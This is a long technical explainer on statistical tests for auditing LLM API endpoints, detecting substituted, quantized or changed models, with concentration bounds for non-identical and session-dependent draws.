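Two long replies that are not identical may still share most of their words, and the test in *Model Equality Testing* uses this. Gao and colleagues choose a kernel, a function K that scores how alike two replies are, and estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD = E[K(y, y′)] + E[K(z, z′)] − 2E[K(y, z)],

where y and y′ are replies from the reference and z and z′ are replies from the endpoint to the same prompt. If the two distributions are equal, replies resemble each other as much across sources as within them, and the MMD is zero.

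The kernel determines what the test can detect. If K is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of squared differences between the two lists of probabilities. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, but estimating it again depends on drawing the same reply more than once. Gao and colleagues had most success with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, so almost any two replies provide some evidence.

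A drawback of the Hamming kernel is that its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model replies AA or BB with equal probability and another replies AB or BA with equal probability. The models never give the same reply, but each token appears half the time at each position under both. The MMD is therefore zero and cannot reveal the difference, however many samples are drawn. Gao and colleagues argue that common changes to a model, such as compression, rarely produce differences of this kind.

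The experiments covered five models, with 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, ten replies per prompt from each source and up to 50 tokens per reply. One altered version of the models was watermarked, which means the software favours certain tokens so that the text can be identified later. The others stored their weights in fewer bits than the 32-bit original. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%.

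The models behind that figure differed widely. Against 8-bit weights, the test's power was 100% for Llama-3 70B and 8% for Llama-3.1 8B. The test was also weak against 16-bit weights (fp16), and its power rose only slowly with more draws. Tests that rely on exact matches eventually reached full power against fp16, which suggests that the Hamming kernel misses most of this difference.

Sample size mattered most where the test performed poorly. Many APIs return text without marking the tokens, so the auditor must compare characters, which is harder. The test on characters detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B in 38% of trials with ten replies per prompt, and in almost all trials with 50.

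Gao and colleagues mostly simulated the threshold of this test by drawing pairs of samples from the reference. An auditor with few reference replies can instead pool the two samples, shuffle the labels many times and see how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the observed one. Neither method relies on a theorem about types. With shuffling, if the draws are i.i.d. and the endpoints match, every labelling is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate is correct for any n and any alphabet. A large alphabet can then harm the test only by making it miss more real differences, and the only evidence about misses comes from the alterations the researchers tried.

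In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models. They flagged 11, including all four from Amazon Bedrock and all four from Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The results show that the outputs differed but do not identify the cause.

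### Scoring replies with the original weights

An auditor who has the model's weights can reduce each reply to one number. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (ICLR 2026) describes a test that does this. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the endpoint, once each, and generates 100 replies to each prompt from a local copy. The auditor then uses the local copy to score every reply. The score is the average log rank of the reply's tokens, where a token's rank is its position in the model's ranking of candidates.

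If the endpoint serves the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local scores. A reply that scores higher than 73 of the 100 local replies has a rank of 0.73, and a random draw breaks ties. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread. The calculation doesn't use the number of possible replies.

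By the data-processing inequality, a test that uses only the scores cannot detect a change that leaves their distribution the same. The paper therefore compares five scores before choosing this one, then tests it on endpoints that send a fraction of requests to a compressed substitute. The table gives each test's power at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1. A useless test would average about 0.05. Both tests used 100 requests to the endpoint.

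| Substitute | Rank-based test | Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

With 100 requests, neither test reliably detects 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Hidden system prompts that try to disable a model's safety training are much easier to detect, and the rank-based test averaged at least 0.858 on all six combinations of model and prompt. The rank-based test also uses ordinary user questions, with one reply to each, so a dishonest provider would have trouble recognising the audit and sending it to the genuine model. It is less sensitive than the Hamming test to trivial formatting, such as a missing space at the start of a reply.

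The need for weights rules out closed models such as GPT or Claude. *API-TAIL*, from October 2026, also scores replies locally. It needs a few hundred requests to detect an endpoint that substitutes another model in 10% of its replies, which costs cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

### Choosing prompts with informative short answers

An auditor can ask questions with short answers instead of trying to analyse long replies better. The chain rule also applies to text, so the divergence between two distributions over replies is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Recording only the first token discards the later terms, but the first term can be large on a well-chosen prompt.

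*One Token Is Enough* (2026) relies on models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, each model favours different numbers, so the distribution of a single token helps to identify it. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of the reference model's knowledge. It keeps those that the reference answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. On 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. Sixteen checks are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test with a false-alarm rate of 17% would raise none in 16 checks about one time in twenty.

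Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. They call these prompts border inputs and query them at the lowest possible temperature. Suppose an update raises the score of one of two tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 73%, a divergence of 0.11 nats, and at 0.001 it rises to nearly 100%, a divergence of 0.69 nats. If the scores had been 1 apart before the update, the model would output the leading token practically every time at low temperature, both before and after the update, so the change would be undetectable in practice.

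Chauvin and colleagues consider a small change to a model's weights as the temperature goes to zero. They prove that, for almost every direction of change, its detectability goes to zero if one token has the highest score and to infinity if two or more tie for it. Exact ties should never occur in theory, but they do in practice, apparently because computers round the scores and the calculation varies slightly from one run to the next.

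To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short random prompts three times each and keeps those whose first output token varies. The auditor then records 50 reference draws for each of five border inputs. To check for a change later, the auditor takes three draws per input, which requires 15 requests in total.

The error rates are easy to work out if the two tokens are equally likely before the change and only one survives it. Three draws from an unchanged model all give the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so a missing token on one input is weak evidence of a change. If the draws are independent, this happens on all five inputs with probability 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. With a single input, eight draws bring the false-alarm rate below 1%. Telling apart the 2% and 5% compliance rates in the two-outcome example took 779 draws for 1% errors, and most of the difference comes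 from the choice of prompt. Chauvin and colleagues average the total variation distance between old and new draws over the five inputs and set a threshold on the average, so not every input has to lose a token.

They tested this on nine open models, altered by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. The method ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A low-temperature version of the Hamming test scored 61% at a similar cost and 88% at $67 a year. With border inputs, the score was 87% even after a single step of further training. Monitoring is cheaper still with word probabilities, where a provider returns them. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin puts the cost of hourly checks with them at $0.14 a year for GPT-4.1.

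At temperature zero, 62% of 93 commercial endpoints had at least one border input among 1,000 prompts. Chauvin and colleagues found five or more on 54 endpoints and checked those endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for as long. They found eight changes, and Together AI's public log confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model.

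The method found no border inputs at any temperature on 18 endpoints. Sixteen of these served reasoning models, which write a long hidden chain of thought before the first visible token, so a cheap one-token reply was impossible. Many other endpoints behaved differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it. Chauvin suspects that providers hard-code some behaviour at zero. If they do, the theory may not apply exactly at the setting the auditor uses, because it describes the limit as temperature approaches zero.

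## Different prompts: independent but not identical draws

Most of the worked numbers so far are for draws from a single distribution, as when an auditor sends the same prompt repeatedly. Real audits use many prompts, and a model may refuse one request 98% of the time and always comply with another. The draws can still be independent, but whether they are identically distributed depends on how the auditor chooses the prompts.

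### Random prompts and fixed lists

Suppose the auditor picks a prompt at random from a pool, with replacement, before each request. If π(x) is the probability of picking prompt x, every prompt–reply pair (x, y) has probability π(x)P(y|x), so the pairs are i.i.d. Gao and colleagues set up their test this way. If the auditor records only the coded reply, the draws are i.i.d. from the average distribution over the pool, and all the earlier bounds apply with that average as the reference.

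This works only if the auditor picks a new prompt for every reply. Suppose the reference model always complies with 2% of the prompts in a large pool and never with the others. An auditor who picks 20 prompts, sends each one ten times and flags the endpoint at eight or more compliant replies would expect a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, as in the earlier test with 200 draws. But one always-compliant prompt produces ten compliant replies, enough to flag the endpoint, so the actual false-alarm rate is the probability of picking at least one such prompt, which is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. The auditor can fix this by treating the 20 prompts as a fixed list and calculating the reference rate for that list instead of the pool.

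With a fixed list, the i-th draw has its own distribution P_i, which depends on the prompt. The average distribution is

P̄ = (1/n) Σ_i P_i,

so a prompt that the auditor sends ten times counts ten times. The draws are independent but not identically distributed.

### Two outcomes

With two outcomes, differences between prompts make the count of compliant replies less variable. Suppose the reference model complies 2% of the time on average over 200 requests. If its rate is 2% on every prompt, the probability of eight or more compliant replies is 4.9%. If its rate is 20% on 20 of the prompts and zero on the other 180, that probability is 3.2%. If it always complies with four prompts and never with the rest, the count is always four, and the test never raises a false alarm.

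Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved that this holds in general. For a fixed average rate and any range of counts that includes the expected count, the count is least likely to land in that range when all the rates are equal. As *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) explains, this makes the binomial the least concentrated distribution the count could have with the same mean.

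An auditor can therefore reuse exact binomial calculations. The test with 779 draws that flags the endpoint at 26 or more compliant replies keeps both error rates below 1% on any fixed list of prompts where the average rates are 2% and 5%. This guarantee relies on the expected counts, 15.6 and 39, lying on the correct sides of the threshold. Otherwise, the binomial calculation can understate the miss rate. In the test with 200 draws and a threshold of eight, a served model with an average rate of 3% has an expected count of only six. The test would miss it 75% of the time if its rate were the same on every prompt, but every time if it always complied with six of the prompts and never with the others.

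### The type bound survives

With more than two outcomes, the method of types still gives a bound. Let Q be any type that has no outcome with zero probability under P̄. Give each outcome a the weight w(a) = Q(a)/P̄(a), and let W be the product of the weights of all n draws. In a sample of type Q, outcome a occurs nQ(a) times, so

W = Π_a ( Q(a)/P̄(a) )^(nQ(a)) = exp( nD(Q||P̄) ).

W is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability of type Q is at most E[W] exp(−nD(Q||P̄)). It remains to show that E[W] is at most 1.

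Because the draws are independent, E[W] is the product of their expected weights, Σ_a P_i(a)w(a). The geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never greater than their arithmetic mean, so

E[W] ≤ ( (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a P_i(a)w(a) )^n = ( Σ_a P̄(a)w(a) )^n = ( Σ_a Q(a) )^n = 1.

Hence

Pr( P̂ = Q ) ≤ exp( −nD(Q||P̄) ).

This technique is called exponential tilting because W is the exponential of the sum of ln(Q/P̄) over the draws. When every P_i equals P, W is the likelihood ratio of Q to P, and its mean under P is at most 1, as before. On a fixed list, some draws may have an expected weight above 1, but others must then have one below 1 to compensate.

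For example, suppose the model complies with one prompt 90% of the time and with another 10% of the time, and the auditor sends each once. The average rate is 50%. For the type in which both replies comply, a compliant reply has weight 2 and any other reply has weight 0. The expected weights for the two prompts are 1.8 and 0.2, and their product is 0.36. The type has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 0.36 times the bound of 0.25. The type with one compliant reply has probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 for i.i.d. draws at the average rate. A fixed list of prompts can therefore make some types more probable than i.i.d. draws would, but never above the bound.

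Adding up over the types outside the ball gives the same result as before,

Pr( D(P̂||P̄) ≥ ε ) ≤ C(n+k−1, k−1) e^(−nε).

With five categories, a radius of 0.05 nats and a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor still needs 531 draws, whether they all come from one prompt or each comes from a different prompt.

In 1963, Hoeffding used the same step with the two means to show that, for independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the average score exceeds its expected value p by h or more is at most exp(−nd(p+h||p)), where d is the two-outcome divergence. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) gives the full proof. The bound also covers graders that score the severity of a reply instead of answering yes or no. If the reference's expected average score is 0.02 and the auditor flags at 0.05, 283 draws keep false alarms below 1%, the same number as for compliance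 rates.

### Convex sets, two samples and Agrawal's bound

The bound for convex sets, which has no prefactor, also holds for a fixed list. Its proof uses an inequality about the closest member Q*, called the Pythagorean inequality in *Sharp finite-sample concentration of independent variables* (Balsubramani, 2020), and a likelihood ratio whose mean is at most 1. On a fixed list, W with weights Q*(a)/P̄(a) replaces that ratio, and its mean is still at most 1. The earlier bound on misses therefore holds with the served model's average distribution in place of P1.

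For a two-sample test, both samples must use the same prompts in the same proportions. If the model hasn't changed, both samples then have the same average distribution P̄, and the probability of a pair of types (A, B) is at most exp(−n[D(A||P̄) + D(B||P̄)]). The rest of the earlier derivation still holds, and the final bound does not depend on P̄. But if the average compliance rate was 2% on last month's prompts and is 5% on today's different prompts, the test may well flag a model that hasn't changed.

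Agrawal's bound on E[exp(λnD(P̂||P̄))] still holds for a fixed list of prompts, but his proof does not carry over directly when k is above 2. The proof fixes the count of one outcome and relies on the remaining draws being i.i.d. over the other outcomes. On a fixed list they are not i.i.d., because the count does not determine which prompts produced that outcome. The bound can instead be proved by comparing the list with i.i.d. draws from P̄.

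Take two draws i and j and replace both of their distributions by the mean of the two, which leaves P̄ unchanged. Hold the other n − 2 draws fixed, and let F(a,b) be the value of exp(λnD(P̂||P̄)) when draws i and j give outcomes a and b. With u(a) = P_i(a) − P_j(a), the replacement changes the expected value by

¼ Σ_a Σ_b u(a) u(b) F(a,b).

The exponent nD(P̂||P̄) is a sum with one term per outcome, so F is a product with one factor per outcome. Let r(a) be the ratio by which one more draw of outcome a multiplies that outcome's factor. Up to a common positive constant, F(a,b) equals r(a)r(b) when a and b differ, and F(a,a) is at least r(a)². The second bound holds because x ln x is convex, so a second draw of a multiplies the factor by at least as much as the first. The double sum is therefore at least the same constant times the square of Σ_a u(a)r(a), so it cannot be negative.

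Each replacement never lowers the expected value, and repeated replacements bring all the distributions as close to P̄ as we like. The expected value on the fixed list is therefore at most its value for i.i.d. draws from P̄, which Agrawal bounds by (1 − λ)^(−(k−1)). His formula follows as before, and the requirement of 270 draws in the running case also holds for a fixed list. The two-sample version extends in the same way if we multiply the bounds for the two independent samples.

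### What the average hides

All these bounds concern the average distribution, and two very different models can have the same average. Suppose an auditor sends two prompts equally often. One asks for help with a crime, and the other is a harmless question that sounds alarming. The reference model helps with the crime 2% of the time and answers the harmless question 98% of the time. The served model's rates are reversed.

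Both models comply 50% of the time on average, and the total number of compliant replies has the same distribution for both. No test based on that total can tell them apart, however many draws the auditor makes. If the auditor records which prompt each reply answers, two draws are nearly enough to tell the models apart. Suppose the auditor sends each prompt once and flags the endpoint if it complies with the first and refuses the second. The false-alarm rate is 0.02², or 0.04%, and the miss rate is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

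Discarding the prompt is a form of coding, and here it lowers the divergence from 3.74 nats per draw to zero. A milder version could easily arise in practice, for example if an update made a model stricter about medical questions and laxer about legal ones.

### Testing prompt by prompt

To catch such changes, the auditor can compare the replies to each prompt with the reference distribution for that prompt. Let n_j be the number of draws for prompt j, P̂_j their type and P_j the reference. A natural statistic is the average divergence per draw,

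(1/n) Σ_j n_j D(P̂_j||P_j).

This is zero only if every prompt's frequencies match its reference exactly, so it does not cancel opposite changes.

The prompts are independent, so Agrawal's bounds on the moment generating function multiply. With m prompts and k categories, the auditor can therefore use his formula with m(k − 1) in place of k − 1. For 25 prompts and five categories, 100 replaces 4.

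The table shows the radius, in nats per draw, that keeps false alarms below 1% with 250 draws in five categories. In the middle row, the auditor divides the prompts into two groups of about equal size, such as harmful and harmless requests, and compares the average distribution within each group.

| What the auditor compares | Method of types | Agrawal's bound | Chi-square approximation (no guarantee) |
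|---|---|---|---|
| One average over all prompts | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Two group averages | 0.15 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 25 prompts, ten draws each | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Testing all 25 prompts separately gives a radius about ten times as large as testing the overall average does. The served model in the five-category example is 0.0623 nats from the reference. If it differed by that much on every prompt, the radius would be just below the difference for the test on the average, but more than eight times the difference for the prompt-by-prompt test. Reducing the prompt-by-prompt radius to 0.05 nats takes 107 draws per prompt, or 2,675 in total.

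Grouping the prompts is often a good compromise. Two groups, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, would catch the model that swapped its answers between them, and the radius would increase by only about half. Swaps within a group would still cancel out. The auditor must choose the groups before reading the replies, for the same reason as with categories.

The sum over prompts is suited to detecting small changes on many prompts. With 250 draws, the auditor flags the endpoint only if the sum reaches 133 nats. Suppose the output distribution changes on only one prompt, and all ten replies to it fall in a category with a reference probability of 2%. Those replies contribute 10 ln 50, or 39 nats, and the other 24 prompts contribute about 48 by chance, so the test would probably miss even this drastic change. An auditor who worries about isolated changes can instead test each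 prompt at a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, which keeps the overall rate below 1%. The threshold for a single prompt is then 17.8 nats, and the same ten replies exceed it.

With two samples and no known reference, the bound is even more demanding. For 25 prompts with ten draws from each endpoint, it requires an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.49 nats, out of a possible 0.69. An auditor with so few replies per prompt would do better to set the threshold by simulation or by shuffling, as Gao and colleagues do. If the list of prompts is fixed, the auditor should shuffle replies between the two endpoints only within each prompt, because replies to different prompts are not interchangeable even when the endpoints match.

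### How many replies to take per prompt

When the alphabet is small and only the average matters, the false-alarm bound depends on the total number of draws, not on how they are spread over the prompts. One reply to each of 531 prompts gives the same guarantee as 531 replies to one prompt, but covers far more of the model's behaviour. With a large alphabet, such as the first token of each reply, the number of replies per prompt matters a great deal.

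*Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, by Garg, Pabbaraju, Shiragur and Valiant, studies a general form of the auditor's problem, which is to decide whether the average of T distributions over k outcomes equals a reference, given c independent draws from each. With i.i.d. draws, counting coincidences solves this with far fewer draws than outcomes. With only one draw from each distribution, no test can do so in the worst case. Even k/2 distributions are not enough to reliably distinguish a uniform average from one at a total variation distance of t = 1/4. For the Llama 3 vocabulary, an auditor could send 64,128 prompts once each and still be unable to tell the two apart. The rate for i.i.d. draws, √k/t², is about 5,700, up to a constant factor.

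The proof uses eight tokens and four prompts. The first model answers each prompt with a different fixed token, so its output distribution for each prompt is a point mass, meaning that all the probability is on one outcome. For each prompt, the second model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and no two prompts share a token. Averaged over the prompts, the second model's distribution is uniform over all eight tokens, while the first model's is uniform over only four of them, so the total variation distance between the two averages is 1/2.

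If the auditor sends each prompt once, both models produce four different tokens, because different prompts never lead to the same token. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which tokens go with which prompts can't tell the two samples apart. In i.i.d. draws from the two average distributions, the first model's tokens would repeat more often, which would let the auditor distinguish the models.

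Asking for a second reply to each prompt resolves the problem, because the first model always repeats its answer and the second does so half the time. The second model has a 1/16 chance of repeating itself on all four prompts, and a chance below 1% of doing so on seven prompts built in the same way.

The general test with two replies per prompt also relies on coincidences. It estimates Σ_a P̄(a)², the probability that two independent draws from the average distribution match. Let Y_t be 1 if the two replies to prompt t match and 0 otherwise, and let Y_st be 1 if the first replies to prompts s and t match. The estimate is

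Z = (1/T²) ( Σ_t Y_t + 2 Σ_{s<t} Y_st ),

whose expected value is exactly Σ_a P̄(a)². In the example with four prompts, Z is always 4/16, or 1/4, for the first model and averages 1/8 for the second, as it should. With only one reply per prompt, the auditor cannot observe Y_t and so has no way to estimate the first sum.

Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of √k/t² + 1/t⁴ prompts, with two replies each, are enough to test against a known reference at distance t. For the Llama vocabulary, the first term dominates when t is above about 0.05, and the rate then matches that for i.i.d. draws. But the constants in the proof are too large for planning. At t = 0.15, they give a bound of more than ten million prompts, compared with the 2.6 million draws that Agrawal's bound requires at a divergence of 0.05 nats.

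When both averages are unknown, they prove that three replies per prompt are enough, with on the order of k^(2/3)/t^(8/3) prompts. This number grows with k at the same rate as for i.i.d. draws but grows faster as t shrinks. They use the third reply to simplify the proof and strongly believe that two would be enough.

### Keeping track of which replies belong together

The auditor must also record which replies answer the same prompt. An ordinary coincidence test pools all the replies and counts every match equally. With two replies per prompt, there are four possible matches between any two prompts but only one within each prompt. The pooled count therefore gives matches within a prompt half the weight they have in Z.

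A better test on the pooled replies would not get around this. Garg and colleagues construct two collections of distributions, one whose average is uniform and one whose average is at a distance of about 0.04 from uniform. Each collection divides the tokens into separate blocks, and two prompts produce replies from each block. In three quarters of the blocks of the uniform collection, the replies to both prompts are spread over the whole block. In the rest, the replies to each prompt come from a different half. In the second collection, every prompt produces some tokens in its block more often than others. The construction sets the probabilities so that pairs, triples and quadruples of matching replies are equally common on average in both collections, and their counts vary by nearly the same amount. As a result, no test that ignores which prompt produced each reply can reliably tell the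 two collections apart, even when the number of replies is proportional to k.

For a large alphabet, the worst design uses every prompt exactly once. Another alternative is to draw the number of replies for each prompt from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so that about 37% of prompts get no reply, 37% get one and 26% get two or more. The pooled replies then have the same distribution as a Poisson number of i.i.d. draws from the average distribution, so the usual tests work even without the prompt labels. Picking prompts at random with replacement has a similar effect, because some prompts come up more than once.

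One reply per prompt can also be enough if the prompts are similar enough. If each prompt's distribution is within a total variation distance of δ/T of the average, treating the whole sample as i.i.d. draws adds at most δ to the error probability. But for T = 250 prompts and δ = 1%, each distribution would have to be within 0.00004 of the average, which is unrealistic for prompts on different subjects. Garg and colleagues leave open how much more variation a test could tolerate.

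Taking two replies per prompt helps only if the second is a fresh draw. If a cache returns the first reply again, every pair matches, and an honest model that spreads its answers over many tokens appears to have a point-mass distribution for each prompt.

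## Shared hidden state within a session

The previous section assumed that draws are independent, though each could have its own distribution. Independence fails when several draws share a condition that the auditor cannot see, such as which server handles them. A session is a block of draws that may share such a condition.

### Two servers

Suppose a service randomly assigns each new account to one of two servers and keeps it there. The model complies with 2% of harmful requests on the first server and 6% on the second, perhaps because the second has an older system prompt. The service is honest, and the auditor knows that the average rate over all accounts is 4%. The auditor opens one account, makes 5,000 draws and flags the endpoint if the type is at least 0.002 nats from the average distribution, which happens with 141 or fewer compliant replies, or with 265 or more.

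If the draws were i.i.d., the two-outcome bound would limit the false-alarm rate to 2e^(−10), or less than 1 in 10,000, but the actual rate is about 99%. An account on the first server produces about 100 compliant replies and almost never as many as 142. An account on the second produces about 300, and at least 265 about 98% of the time. Taking more draws brings the false-alarm rate even closer to 100%.

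This failure comes from a slight dependence between draws. Each draw on its own has a 4% chance of being compliant. After one compliant reply, the odds are 3 to 1 that the account is on the second server, so the next draw has a 5% chance. The correlation between two draws is only about 0.01, but it applies to all 12.5 million pairs among the 5,000 draws.

If the service chose a server independently for each request, the draws would be i.i.d. at 4%, and the false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 100,000. The bound holds even if two servers behave differently, unless the service sends all of an account's requests to the same one.

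### Exchangeable draws and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence of draws is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. I.i.d. draws are exchangeable, and so are the draws from one account in the example. A particular sequence of n replies with j compliant ones has probability

½ × 0.02^j × 0.98^(n−j) + ½ × 0.06^j × 0.94^(n−j),

and the order does not appear in the formula.

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no outcomes has this structure. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, set out, later work extended the theorem to much more general outcomes. For a finite alphabet it gives

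P(x_1, …, x_n) = ∫ Q(x_1) × … × Q(x_n) dμ(Q),

where μ is a probability distribution over possible output distributions Q. The draws behave as if the service first picked Q at random according to μ and then produced every reply independently from Q. In the example, μ gives probability ½ to each server.

The theorem needs a sequence that could continue forever. If an endpoint answers a yes/no question twice and always gives two different answers, in random order, the pair is exchangeable. But no mixture can produce it, because two independent draws from any Q match with positive probability. For finite sequences the theorem holds approximately. According to *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026), the distribution of any m draws from an exchangeable sequence of length N is within a total variation distance of m(m − 1)/(2N) of a mixture. For ten draws out of 1,000, that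 is 0.045. The argument conditions on the type of the whole sequence. The m draws are then a sample without replacement from N replies with those frequencies, which is nearly the same as sampling with replacement when m is small.

Exchangeability also limits what an auditor can learn from one session. As with i.i.d. draws, the order of the replies adds no information about the hidden condition beyond the counts. The log from an account on the 6% server has the same distribution as one from a service that complies 6% of the time everywhere. In a long session the type converges to that session's Q, but the auditor learns nothing about the rest of μ. Chen (2004), in *Large Deviations for Exchangeable Observations with Applications*, notes that estimation usually takes several independent copies of the sequence. Chen also proves a version of Sanov's theorem for n copies of n draws each. The probability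 of a misleading estimate of μ falls exponentially in n, the number of copies, although the auditor has made n² draws.

### Why the probability stops falling

When all samples in a session share one hidden condition, the probability that the type falls outside the KL ball tends to the probability that the hidden distribution Q is outside it. The case where Q lies exactly on the boundary needs separate treatment. The first server is 0.0063 nats from the average distribution and the second is 0.0045. With a radius of 0.002, both are outside the ball, so the false-alarm rate tends to 100%. With a radius of 0.005, only the first is outside, so the rate tends to 50%.

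Hidden conditions can also vary continuously. Jauregui and Tsallis (2014), in *Convergence of the probability of large deviations*, study a family of exchangeable yes/no sequences in which each outcome has a 50% chance of "yes". In one of them, the hidden rate of "yes" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of at most 30% "yes" in 1,000 draws is then 301/1,001, and it approaches 0.3 as the number of draws grows. For 1,000 independent draws, the probability would be less than 10^(−35).

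With a radius larger than 0.0063 nats, both servers are inside the ball and the false-alarm rate does fall exponentially, but slowly. Dinwoodie and Zabell (1992), in *Large Deviations for Exchangeable Random Vectors*, prove that under suitable conditions the exponent for a mixture is the smallest of the exponents for its components. A type Q therefore has exponent

min( D(Q||P_1), D(Q||P_2) ),

where P_1 and P_2 are the distributions on the two servers. At a radius of 0.01 nats, the smallest value outside the ball is 0.00053, about a nineteenth of the exponent for i.i.d. draws. With 5,000 draws, the actual false-alarm rate is about 0.7%, while the i.i.d. bound gives 4 × 10^(−22).

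The minimum does not depend on how often the service uses each server. If a server gets one account in a million, the probability it contributes is multiplied by a millionth. That factor stays fixed as n grows, while the probability shrinks exponentially, so the factor does not affect the exponent. Biggins's *Large Deviations for Mixtures* treats the more general case in which the weights change with n.

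Dinwoodie and Zabell add that these exponents are typically not convex in Q. In the example, the exponent is zero at 2% and 6% but 0.0040 at 4%, so a long session is unlikely to produce an observed rate close to the true average of 4%. The auditor has centred the ball on the average distribution, which no account receives.

### Sessions replace draws in the exponent

The auditor can fix this by using several sessions and counting sessions, not draws, as the sample size. Suppose the auditor makes m draws in each of S independent sessions, so that n = Sm, and let P̄ be the average distribution of all n draws. The draws within a session may depend on each other in any way.

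In the tilting argument of the previous section, outcome a had weight w(a) = Q(a)/P̄(a), and the product of the weights was exp(nD(Q||P̄)) for every sample of type Q. When the draws in a session move together, the mean of that product can be enormous. Its m-th root is safer. Let G_s be the geometric mean of the m weights in session s. For every sample of type Q,

G_1 × G_2 × … × G_S = exp( S D(Q||P̄) ).

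By Jensen's inequality, G_s is at most the arithmetic mean of the same weights, A_s. The expected value of an arithmetic mean depends only on the distribution of each draw taken singly, so the dependence inside the session drops out at this step. The sessions are independent, which gives

E[G_1 × … × G_S] ≤ E[A_1] × … × E[A_S] ≤ ( (1/S) Σ_s E[A_s] )^S = ( Σ_a P̄(a)w(a) )^S = 1.

Markov's inequality then yields

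Pr( P̂ = Q ) ≤ exp( −S D(Q||P̄) ).

The sessions need not have the same average distribution as each other, because the second inequality is the one that handled different prompts.

The bound for convex sets carries over in the same way, with weights Q*(a)/P̄(a), so the prefactor for two outcomes is again only 2. With two outcomes, Hoeffding's bound for scores also applies directly, with S in place of n, because the sessions' compliance rates are independent scores between 0 and 1.

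For more outcomes, summing over types leaves a prefactor that still grows with all n draws, which Agrawal's bound avoids. If we pick one draw at random from each session, the S draws are independent and their average distribution is P̄. The full type P̂ is the average of the types over all such picks. KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so exp(λS D(P̂||P̄)) is at most the average over picks of the same expression with each pick's type in place of P̂. The expected value of exp(λS D(P̂||P̄)) is therefore at most (1 − λ)^(−(k−1)), as for S draws from a fixed list of prompts. Agrawal's formula follows with S in place of n.

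In the running case of five categories, a radius of 0.05 nats and a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor needs 270 sessions, regardless of how many draws each contains. With ten draws per session, summing over types would require about 740 sessions. In the two-outcome example, 1,309 sessions keep both error rates below 1% if the average rates are 2% and 5%.

The sessions should be of equal size. If the largest has m draws, the same proof gives an exponent of n/m. If an auditor makes 100 draws from one account and ten from each of 90 others, the 1,000 draws count as ten sessions. If the auditor discards 90 draws from the large account, by a rule fixed before reading the replies, the remaining 910 count as 91 sessions.

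### Conditions that overlap

Draws cannot always be split into independent sessions, because a reply might depend both on the account's server and on how busy the service was in that hour. Gavinsky, Saks and colleagues (2012), in *A Tail Bound for Read-k Families of Functions*, cover this case for draws with two possible outcomes. They assume that each draw is a function of independent hidden variables, and they divide the usual exponent by the largest number of draws that any one variable affects.

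Their proof conditions the hidden variables on the count being extreme. The extreme event has probability e^(−D), where D is the divergence of this conditional distribution from the original one. They then use Shearer's lemma, an inequality about entropies of overlapping groups of variables, to show that D is at least the sum of the divergences for the separate outcomes, divided by the maximum overlap. *Concentration of Submodular Functions and Read-k Families Under Negative Dependence* (2023) gives a simpler proof that follows the standard argument for independent draws with an extra power in the exponent.

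Suppose an auditor makes one draw per hour from each of 20 accounts for 20 hours. Each account affects 20 draws, and so does each hour, so the 400 draws count as only 20. If the auditor instead makes all 400 draws in one hour, from 400 accounts, they count as one, because a fault during that hour could affect them all.

### The design effect

Counting each session as a single draw is sometimes exact. If a cache returns each session's first reply m times, the type of all n draws is the type of S independent draws, one from each session. Gavinsky and colleagues use the same construction to show that no larger exponent can hold in general.

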